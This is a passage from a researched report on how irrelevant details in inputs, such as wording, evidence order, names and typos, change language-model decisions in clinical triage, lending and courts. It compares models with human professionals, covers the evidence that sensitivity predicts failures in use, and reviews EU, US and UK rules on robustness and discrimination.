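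These comparisons with people are rough. The human figures come from earlier studies with different scenarios, and the compensation figure comes from real cases, where prestigious employers may differ from other employers in more than prestige. Liu also averaged only about ten valid answers per prompt, so one extreme answer can change the results substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. If its $74.5 million average for the prestigious employer covers ten answers, removing the $325 million award would cut the average to about $47 million and the ratio from 3.1 to 1.9.

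### Dice, meal breaks and mortality rates

Most of the evidence on professionals predates language models, and researchers still dispute parts of it. The best-known effect in sentencing is anchoring, in which a person's judgment shifts towards a number they have just seen. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack reported in 2006 that German legal professionals who rolled a high number on loaded dice gave an invented shoplifter an average sentence of about eight months, compared with about five months for those who rolled a low number. The experiment was small and used a written case, with no lawyers arguing about the sentence. In a real court, the usual anchor is the prosecutor's request, which may carry some information about similar cases.

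The most famous field study is weaker evidence. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues examined about 1,100 Israeli parole rulings. As Liu recounts, the chance of a favourable ruling was about 65% just after a food break, then fell almost to zero before the next one. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session and were less likely to win parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that scheduling could produce much of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, quick refusals will fill the last slots. The study therefore can't show how much hunger or fatigue changes a ruling. A tester can give a model the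 same case twice and change only an irrelevant detail, but the study couldn't compare rulings on the same prisoner's case before and after a break.

Experiments on doctors avoid the scheduling problem by assigning versions of a case at random. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. About 84% chose surgery when they read that 90% of patients survive the first month, but 50% did when they read the equivalent statement that 10% die in the first month. A reader might still take the mention of deaths as a warning from the writer, and changing the tone of a patient's message raises the same difficulty. Bessis and colleagues also cite a 1998 study by Bergus and colleagues in which doctors' diagnoses depended on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination first.

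Patients' race and sex can also affect doctors' decisions. Kevin Schulman and colleagues showed 720 doctors recorded interviews with actors describing chest pain, and reported in 1999 that the odds of referral for a heart procedure were 40% lower for Black patients and for women. Lisa Schwartz and colleagues pointed out that the referral rate was 90.6% for white men, Black men and white women, and 78.8% for Black women. Many readers had mistaken 40% lower odds for 40% fewer referrals. The general effect of race was much smaller than the headlines suggested, but doctors still referred Black women almost 12 percentage points less often than other patients with the same symptoms.

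### One model or many people

A single model repeats its errors on every file, whereas the errors of different judges or loan officers can partly offset each other. If three judges are each wrong in 20% of cases, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in about 10%. If a model is wrong in the same 20% of cases every time it runs, a majority vote of three runs is still wrong in 20%.

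But people share biases too. The experiments on order, framing and race detect an average bias across many people, which a vote can't remove. If all three judges give more weight to the last speaker, adding judges mostly makes the advantage of speaking last more reliable.

Variation between people is itself a form of unequal treatment, and Katz and Zamir found far less variation in models than in people. The statistics that Bessis and colleagues report imply that, for the same case with the evidence in the same order, ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points among people, 1 point for GPT-4o and 0.65 for GPT-5.2. Among people, the 1.3-point effect of order was therefore small compared with the differences between readers. Because GPT-5.2's ratings varied less, the test for an order effect gave a stronger statistical result for GPT-5.2 than for people, although the effect was only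 a third as large.

A judge also has to give reasons, and a losing party can appeal. These requirements protect people well against errors that appear in the reasons, such as a misread statute. Giving reasons did little to expose the influence of sympathy in the war crimes experiment, where the judges' reasons never mentioned the defendants. A model's explanation may be no better, since Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. His argument for human judges rests more on accountability. In a close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A court could still allow an appeal from a model to a judge, which would keep much of that protection but add delay.

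It is easier to test a model before deployment than to test a judge. Bessis and colleagues collected 2,880 final ratings from each model across four sets of instructions. The war crimes experiment took about 29 hours of federal judges' time and produced 32 decisions. A judge who has read one version of a case can't approach the other version fresh, so these experiments compare groups of judges and reveal almost nothing about any individual judge. A litigant may know that judges on average lean towards a sympathetic party without knowing whether the judge in their own case does. Test results can describe a particular model much more specifically, but they may stop applying when the developer updates it.

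### What would a fair comparison require?

People and models should receive the same cases, with the same perturbations, instructions and choice of answers. The cases should be new, because a model may have seen published experiments in training. Liu changed names, settings and numbers for this reason. The people should be those who would do the work, with their usual time and records. A clinic considering a model to answer night-time messages should compare it with the night nurse, or with no reply until morning if that is what patients now get, rather than with a panel of senior doctors who have an hour per case.

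Models and professionals both also need a repeat baseline, which is how much their answers vary when the case stays the same. This is harder to measure for people. Researchers can give a doctor an identical case months later, after the doctor has probably forgotten it, to measure how much one person's decisions vary. They can also give the case to two doctors to measure how much colleagues differ. The difference between colleagues is the relevant baseline for a patient who sees whichever doctor is free.

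Suppose two judges disagree on 30% of identical files, and on 34% when one of them reads the evidence in reverse order. Suppose also that two runs of a model disagree on 4% of identical files, and on 14% when the order changes. Changing the order adds four percentage points of disagreement for the judges and ten for the model. If the extra changes favour whoever speaks last, a party who must always speak first has reason to prefer the judges. Someone who objects to any arbitrary difference between like cases has reason to prefer the model, because its total disagreement is 14%, compared with 34% for the judges. Researchers would also need to count the harmful changes for both the judges and the model, using the same reference answers.

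The test should include professionals working with the model, because many will use it that way. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most federal judges already use AI tools in some capacity. A judge who reads a model's draft might notice that it gave too much weight to the last witness. But if the judge shares that tendency, or assumes that a computer doesn't have it, the draft could make the final decision depend more on the order of the witnesses than if the judge had worked alone.

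## Does sensitivity in tests predict failures in use?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a system's sensitivity before launch predicts harm afterwards. There is good evidence that unstable answers are wrong more often than stable ones, but comparisons between models give mixed results. A model that often changes its answers in tests won't necessarily cause frequent failures in use, partly because a nurse or a judge may catch the error first.

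### Are unstable answers more often wrong?

If a question has one right answer and a model answers two versions of it differently, at least one of those answers is wrong. So a model that changes its answer on 20% of such questions has an average error rate of at least 10% across the two versions. But a model that rarely changes its answer can still have a high error rate.

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) measured the link in 16 models on six benchmarks, none of them clinical. They put a harmless sentence in front of each question. For example, they began an arithmetic question about visitors to Buckingham Palace with a remark that many tourists had visited an ancient castle. They collected 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, then scored how far the two sets differed. For comparison, they also paraphrased the question or repeated it unchanged, and scored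 how well the answers agreed.

The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stability score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance is 0.5 if the score carries no information about whether an answer is right, and 1 if it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

| Benchmark | Harmless sentence added | Question paraphrased | Question repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
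| Arithmetic problems | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Facts in long answers | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Computer programs | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Short factual questions | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Common sense | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| High-school statistics | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Stability strongly predicts correctness in arithmetic but only very weakly in statistics. On the two factual benchmarks, the rank correlation between stability and correctness was 0.62 for long answers and 0.64 for short ones.

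On all six benchmarks, repeating the question predicted correctness slightly better than paraphrasing it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model writing the paraphrases sometimes changed the question's meaning. Adding the harmless sentence predicted correctness better than plain repetition, but only by about 0.02 to 0.08. Repetition therefore seems to provide much of the useful information, and it is easier than measuring sensitivity and needs no experts to decide what is irrelevant.

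In medicine, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested whether stable answers rest on the reasons models give for them. Six models answered 150 US licensing exam questions ten times each and named the clinical concepts behind their answers. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again, counting the concept as a real cause if the answer changed. Only 23% of the concepts met this test. The more consistently a model answered a question, the smaller the share of its stated concepts that met it (rank correlation −0.47). Correctness had a similar correlation with that share (−0.44).

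Bolla and colleagues conclude that accuracy and consistency are misleading signs of faithful reasoning. Their test does not establish this, because their formula does not subtract how often the answer changes when the same prompt is simply repeated. If a model gives each of two diagnoses half the time, its answer will change after about half of the deletions, whatever is deleted, so it will seem to use half of its stated reasons. Unstable answers therefore get high scores, which alone could produce a negative correlation between consistency and measured faithfulness. A sound diagnosis can also stay the same when one clue is removed, just as a doctor who sees five signs of appendicitis has no need to reconsider if one is missing.

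The same experiment does support the link between instability and error. Wrong answers changed after 40% of the deletions and right answers after 21%. The deletions removed relevant facts, though, so these figures don't measure sensitivity to irrelevant ones.

A clinic can't assume that stable answers are right, especially with a weak model. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) gave five small models medical questions in five styles, including formal language, plain language and an instruction to answer as a physician. Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, chose the same answer in all five styles on 127 of 200 licensing exam questions. It was wrong every time on 77 of those, so at most 50 of the 127 stable answers (39%) were right. On the other 73 questions, its most common answer was right at least 30 times (41%). Gemma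 2's stable answers were therefore no more likely to be right than its most common answers on the questions where it wavered. A clinic that had a nurse check only the unstable cases would have missed all 77 errors.

### Do more sensitive models make more errors?

The studies by Bolla and colleagues and by Hariprasad used questions from the same licensing exam collection, but their results suggest opposite conclusions. The first six models in the table are from Bolla and colleagues' study, and the last four are from Hariprasad's. The two studies calculated stability differently, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

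| Model | Stability across wordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 90% | 87% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 79% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% | 72% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 49% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 89% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 49% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 70% | 48% |

Among the first six models, stability and accuracy have a correlation of 0.99, or 0.97 without OpenBioLLM, the weakest. A hospital choosing between these six would learn almost nothing from a sensitivity test if it had already tested their accuracy.

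Among newer chatbots too, the more consistent models made fewer major safety errors. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 respiratory questions to three chatbots in July 2026 and repeated every question about ten days later. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent advice on 94% of the questions, and physicians found major safety errors in 3% of its first replies. The figures were 89% and 6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 85% and 10% for Grok 4.1. The study measured variation on exact repeats, not sensitivity to wording. With only three models, the rankings by consistency and safety would match by chance one time in six.

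Hariprasad describes consistency and accuracy as largely independent. Of the four models in the table, Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate on all three sets of questions. Most of the accuracy gaps on the licensing exam were too small to rule out chance, but on questions about biomedical research, Llama 3.2 scored 65% and Gemma 2 scored 33%. The table omits the study's fifth model, Meditron, because it had no training in following instructions and often gave no usable answer.

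Differences in ability may explain the conflict. A strong model is usually stable because it keeps getting the answer right, but a weak one can be stable because of a bias, such as always choosing option B. Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 may have acquired such biases from the larger model that developers used to train it, but did not test this. In the Llama and Mistral families, Wu and colleagues found that stability was generally more closely linked to correctness in larger models. Among the strong models that hospitals and banks are likely to choose, the more sensitive ones therefore probably make more errors, but their accuracy scores should already show this.

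A useful test of whether sensitivity predicts failures would compare models with similar accuracy. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) came closest to this in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, which covered ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They measured whether a model agrees with itself when it first writes something and then evaluates it, which is a different kind of consistency from giving the same answer when irrelevant details change. In one test, the model rewrites a question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve the new question. They also recorded how often each model reproduced clinical mistakes from a physician-validated collection.

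After adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions, the more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes. The log-odds coefficient was 1.116, which means the odds of reproducing a mistake rise by about 12% for each 0.1 increase in self-consistency, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

That result comes from only ten models, although the analysis has 440 combinations of model and medical concept. Allowing for this more than doubles the standard error and gives a p-value of 0.036, which is modest evidence. Within a single model, self-consistency did not predict which concepts would cause mistakes (the coefficient fell to 0.147, p = 0.66). The association also became much weaker when the researchers left out one of their twelve tests, the one on correct answers with incomplete reasons.

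Agreement between a model's two roles also differs from stability under rewording. A model that approves nearly everything it reads could agree with itself on many of these tests and still change its answer whenever a patient makes a typo. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they need to separate this tendency to say yes from genuine self-consistency. Their finding is a reason not to trust a model just because it approves its own work, but it isn't evidence that models become more dangerous as they become less sensitive to irrelevant details.

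### What went wrong when people used the models?

Patients leave out symptoms and ignore good advice, so a bad outcome doesn't always come from a bad answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by testing the same models alone and with human users. They gave 1,298 UK adults invented medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be involved and what care to seek. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, for most a search engine or a trusted website.

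The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they received the full scenario, and in 66% to 73% when they conversed with participants. The participants named one in fewer than 35% of their final answers, less often than the control group did, and were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care.

The first of those losses happened partly because participants didn't give the models enough information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's opening message left out something important. Only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also misread some messages. The second loss, between the model's reply and the participant's decision, was not entirely the participants' fault. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and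 people without medical training had to choose among them.

A perturbation test would miss most of this because it cannot detect what happens when a patient forgets to mention a relevant fact or what happens after the model replies.

One pair of conversations does look like sensitivity. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The cause may be ordinary variation between runs, though, rather than the wording.

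Bean and colleagues did not measure sensitivity before the trial, but they checked two other possible predictors, and both performed poorly. For some conditions, models scored above 80% on exam questions while their users scored below 20% in the trial. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. When these simulated patients chose the right care 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only two or three points more often. The simulation did not predict how well people named conditions. Both tests had seemed reasonable beforehand, which is a good reason to check a sensitivity score against real use before relying on it.

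Clinicians can catch a model's mistakes, though they may also disregard its good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant after adjustment.

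An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed 195 of the alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel considered 716 of those decisions unjustified. In this sample, the officers used the advice poorly much more often than the model gave poor advice. The trial covered only one system, so it cannot show whether a system more sensitive to irrelevant details would have done worse.

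Few studies have followed a chatbot that the public uses without supervision. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, examined all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of a German service that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. An automatic grader rated 1,803 conversations good. Clinicians confirmed five critical errors among 45 flagged conversations, then found four more in a random sample of 100 that the grader had rated good. If that 4% rate applies to all 1,803, about 72 of them contained a critical error (plausible range 29 to 177).

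In one of the confirmed cases, the system failed to give its emergency response even though the user had explicitly expressed suicidal thoughts. Lange and colleagues classified some of the nine errors as "robustness" errors, but that label does not show that different wording would have produced a safe reply. Clinicians had tried the chatbot informally before launch, but nobody had carried out a structured safety validation, so the study has no earlier sensitivity score to compare with these errors.

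### Did sensitivity cause the failures of ChatGPT Health?

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health product on invented patients, so it can't show what happens in real use, but it varied irrelevant details and counted dangerous answers in the same experiment. The product's advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. Of these errors, 28 came from the 32 versions of a single case, an asthma attack. Because the product made the same error in most versions, a flip rate would have made its asthma advice look fairly reliable.

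The other five errors were in a case of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) that included the patient's test results. The advice was too weak in one of eight versions with a white patient and in four of eight with a Black patient. Chance could easily produce a difference that large in so few responses, and the study found no significant effect of race overall.

Remarks by friends or relatives that played down the symptoms had a clearer effect. In borderline cases, they raised the share of responses with a changed level of urgency from 3.3% to 13.3%. But 30 of the 32 changed responses were still within the range that physicians considered acceptable, so the changes were rarely harmful.

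A more worrying case involved a 27-year-old who reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The product displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions that contained only the patient's own account, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. Normal results do not make suicidal thoughts less serious, so this sensitivity could lead to a death. A standard test that varies typos, names and tone would not have revealed it. How well a sensitivity score predicts failures therefore depends on whether the tester varied the features that matter.

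The failure rate in such a test also depends on the test's format. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergency cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original prompt required the models to choose one of four lettered levels of urgency, and 17% of responses recommended care that was not urgent enough. The share rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely. It fell to 21% when they kept the patient's wording but required a letter again.

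In every free-text failure, the model recommended same-day care, which the automatic graders placed one level below going to the emergency department immediately. Many free-text answers also told patients to seek more urgent care if they had certain signs, but the score for a single reply cannot include what would happen next. The effect was reversed in a separate set of scenarios, where GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 of their free-text replies, but in no more than six of 25 when they had to choose a letter. Because these differences are so large, failures in a structured test are a poor substitute for failures in use for validating a sensitivity score.

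### Can incident reports fill the gap?

Official records of real events are not suited to this question. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning. Of those reports, 16% described actual harm, but nobody knows how many times people used the devices without reporting anything, so the records give no reliable rate of harm. They also cover many kinds of software besides language models.

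*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports to the US regulator into 27 broad types of problem, one of which covers software, including AI. These categories don't identify wording as a cause. An investigator could find out that the software failed, but not whether it would have worked if the patient had spelled a symptom correctly. Patients can't report that either, because they see only one reply.

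### A study that would test the prediction

No published study appears to have measured the sensitivity of several systems before deployment and then compared it with their failures in use. Such a study could test perhaps 20 systems that answer patients' messages. Before launch, the researchers would register a fixed set of perturbations, drawn from real messages and weighted by how often each occurs. They would then measure each system's accuracy, repeat baseline and net change in harmful errors. Developers would have to leave the systems unchanged during the study, or the researchers would have to repeat the tests after each update. The operators of the Parkinson's chatbot left it unchanged for 129 days.

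The researchers would assign patients to systems at random, because otherwise a system in a clinic with sicker patients might seem more dangerous than it was. With patients' consent, the researchers would log each message and reply and later ask what the patient did. Clinicians who did not know the test scores would review every flagged conversation. They would also review a random sample of the rest, because four of the nine confirmed errors in the Parkinson's study came from conversations that the automatic grader had rated good. For each error, the clinicians would record whether the patient had left out a crucial fact, the model had given bad advice despite having the facts, or the patient had not followed good advice.

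The researchers could test whether wording caused a particular failure by sending the original message and a clean rewording to the same version of the system, ten times each.

| Dangerous replies to the original message | Dangerous replies to the clean rewording | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | The wording |
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | A gap in the model's knowledge or in the patient's account |
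| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Variation between identical runs |

The main analysis would compare two forecasts of each system's error rate, one based on accuracy alone and one based on accuracy and sensitivity. If the second forecast did no better on systems the researchers had set aside, the sensitivity test would add nothing for this purpose. The systems should have similar accuracy but differ in sensitivity. If the two measures were correlated at 0.99, as in the figures from Bolla and colleagues, the standard error for sensitivity's separate effect would be about seven times as large as if they were uncorrelated.

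The study would also need many systems, because even a million conversations with three chatbots would give only three data points for the correlation between sensitivity and failure. After adjustment for accuracy, that correlation would have to be above about 0.67 to be statistically significant with ten systems, and above about 0.46 with 20.

Clinician-reviewed errors are a more practical outcome than deaths or hospital admissions. Reviewing about 2,300 conversations per system would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare clinical events could require more than 100,000 patients.

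A bank or a court could run a similar study that measures wrongly refused refunds or legal errors. It would have to review a random sample of decisions as well as the ones people challenged, since people may not know that wording affected their case.

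## What do existing rules require?

Hospitals, banks and courts have to follow rules on the quality and fairness of their decisions, and many of these rules still apply when a language model helps to decide. Some impose a general duty of robustness, meaning that a system should keep performing well when its inputs vary. Others forbid decision-makers to use a particular trait, such as race or sex, but none of the rules discussed here sets a maximum flip rate.

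A robustness duty can cover any irrelevant feature, including typos and the order of options, but it usually lets the developer decide how much variation is acceptable. A ban on using certain traits protects every individual, though only against the use of the traits it lists. Suppose a lender's model decides 98% of applications correctly but refuses one qualified applicant only because her name suggests that she is Black. The lender may have met a robustness duty and still have discriminated against her, and the model's overall accuracy is not a defence to discrimination.

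### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, puts many of its duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. Typos in a patient's message seem to count as such errors, but the article doesn't mention wording or the order of answer options, and it sets no numerical threshold.

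Under Article 9, developers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance. A developer could set a limit on the excess flip rate or set only a minimum accuracy. Either way, the developer must include the test results in the technical documentation and tell deployers how accurate and robust the system is.

Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and developers must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A test set for a patient-message system might not be representative if it contained only fluent, tidy messages. But because the article concerns the data, it doesn't explicitly require anyone to test a system with counterfactual pairs. A 2026 amendment makes some bias checks easier by extending the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according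 to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to a date that depends on how the system is used. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before most of those duties would have applied.

| Use of the model | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking emergency patients by urgency | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
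| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Pricing a person's life or health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Helping a judge to interpret or apply the law | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Acting as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Checking a company's loan application | Not listed | – |
| Deciding a motor insurance claim or a customer's refund | Not listed | – |

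Some listed systems are exempt from the duties because they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. Systems already on the market before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The Act could also matter less for medical devices than the table suggests because, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the European Commission may limit its application where other product laws contain similar requirements.

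Technical standards should eventually explain what "appropriate" robustness means. Authorities presume that a system meets a legal requirement of the Act if it meets the matching standard formally adopted by the EU. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. The rest were still under development, so developers have no official EU test of robustness to follow.

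Guidance from outside the EU doesn't set a pass mark either. The US standards agency, NIST, sought comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft about benchmark tests of language models. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary and intended to make results more valid and reproducible. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, published its own best practices in July, but they don't cover how to interpret results. A developer could follow this guidance and still have to decide for itself whether a 5% flip rate is acceptable.

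### Which medical software do device rules cover?

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

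- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients directly remains a device, although the FDA does not enforce the device requirements against every patient product. A model that suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor might be exempt, but the same model would be a device if it told patients whether to go to hospital. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning.

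The January guidance also relaxes the FDA's treatment of software that gives only one recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that recommends either a surgeon or non-surgical care for patients with chronic back pain, subject to a professional's review. If an irrelevant detail changed that recommendation, the FDA would not necessarily have examined the program before it was used.

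For exempt software, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the data and validation studies that identifies any patient groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. It also recommends that the output alert the professional to missing, corrupted or unexpected input. A garbled message might count as corrupted input, but the guidance is not binding and sets no limit on how much irrelevant details may change the output.

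The exemption relies on the professional to catch errors. A doctor can catch a misread guideline by looking it up, but a single plausible recommendation doesn't show whether an irrelevant detail would have changed it.

Software that remains a device may need FDA review before sale, depending on its risk. A January 2025 FDA draft recommends that developers of AI devices report performance for relevant groups of patients and study whether results are repeatable. On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports. The guidance issued three weeks later still cites the international version of the withdrawn document among existing policies, so developers could reasonably be unsure how much weight to give it. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative models in November 2024 and November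 2025, but its advice does not bind developers.

Whether software counts as a medical device in Britain depends heavily on what its developer intends it to do. The UK regulator, the MHRA, said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model adapted for a medical purpose probably is one. The rules usually cover software that applies automated reasoning to a patient's details, even if a doctor makes the final decision, but not software that only displays reference material.

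The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 adopt the essential requirements of an older EU directive, under which developers must design programmable systems for "repeatability, reliability and performance" and validate software according to the state of the art. EU device law now has a similar requirement that explicitly covers stand-alone software. Repeatability corresponds to a low repeat baseline, and reliability could reasonably include giving stable answers when patients misspell words. Manufacturers must support their claims with technical files and clinical evaluations, but neither law sets an acceptable flip rate.

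### Bank guidance leaves out generative models

For 15 years, US guidance on model risk came close to recommending perturbation tests. The 2011 version advised banks to check, where appropriate, how small changes in inputs affected a model's output. It was written with numerical models in mind, such as one that forecasts losses when interest rates rise, but the same idea applies to changes in an applicant's spelling.

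Three federal regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The testing section of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends trying a model on new data and comparing alternative assumptions, but does not mention small changes in inputs. KPMG's *From Compliance to Value* says that under the old guidance, banks often ran sensitivity and stability tests only to show compliance, and wasted effort on models that posed little risk.

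The change has little direct effect on language models because a footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, adds that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI.

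The OCC supervises national banks. On 4 November it gave its examiners a framework for AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), covers uses including credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, even when the technology is simple. A basic program that can move money may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

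The OCC's supervisory framework suggests that banks may adapt their validation to models whose answers vary between runs, and may monitor rare, harmful events as well as average performance (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). A bank that followed both suggestions would have good reason to count how often irrelevant details change a model's answer in a harmful way. But the framework creates no enforceable standards and doesn't change banks' existing legal duties.

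Examiners can still ask about AI. The OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise it in every routine examination, though mostly to gather facts, according to a Reuters report cited by Tolomia (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a set of questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. A bank that had never tested its model with different names or wordings would have little to show an examiner who asked about such tests.

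### When a changed name is evidence of discrimination

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits all lenders, whatever technology they use, from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion and national origin in any part of a credit transaction. According to the official commentary on its main regulation, treating applicants differently on such grounds is illegal even if the lender doesn't consciously intend to discriminate. A lender therefore can't defend itself just by showing that nobody told the model to use race.

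Counterfactual pairs are useful evidence here. If a lender's own system approved fewer applications when they were labelled Black, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the mortgage experiment, the system's average accuracy would not rebut the charge that race had changed decisions about applicants. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, when it asked whether changing the employee's sex would have changed the employer's choice.

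If a model changes its decision once after a change of name, that proves little unless the tester knows how often the decision changes when the same application is run again. An applicant would have a much stronger case if 20 runs with her own name produced six approvals and 20 runs with a name associated with white people produced 18. The tester should also swap names within the same racial group. If that changes just as many decisions, the model may be sensitive to names in general and not to race. The lender would then have a robustness problem, but the changed decisions would be poor evidence of racial discrimination.

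Making typos is not a protected trait, so a rejected applicant who writes in a second language would usually have to argue that penalising typos disproportionately harms people of a particular national origin. US lawyers call this disparate impact, and British and EU lawyers call it indirect discrimination. A decision-maker can often defend such a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need, but a lender would find it difficult to justify refusing a loan because of typos.

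That argument has become harder to make to US federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the concept from its credit regulation. Neither step permits lenders to use race itself, so evidence from tests that change only a name remains relevant whether or not the Bureau adopts its proposal.

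British public bodies must also check for possible discrimination before anyone has proved it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court set no numerical limit on bias. A public agency that used a language model to assess benefit claims would probably need to take similar steps, and the developer's assurance might not be enough.

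### Giving reasons for a refusal

US lenders must give a refused applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal, or explain how to obtain them. Telling the applicant that they failed the lender's internal standards isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

Sensitivity makes this duty harder to meet. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and cites the applicant's high debt, but its model approves the same file with two paragraphs swapped. The stated reason may be true, because an applicant with less debt might have got the loan under either order, but it is incomplete because the order also affected the outcome.

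In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU data-protection law entitles people to a meaningful explanation when a computer makes a significant decision about them. It suggested that a company could explain how far a change in the person's data would have altered the result. That is close to reporting a counterfactual pair, although the court was concerned with the data a system uses, such as income, not typos.

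### The four-fifths rule

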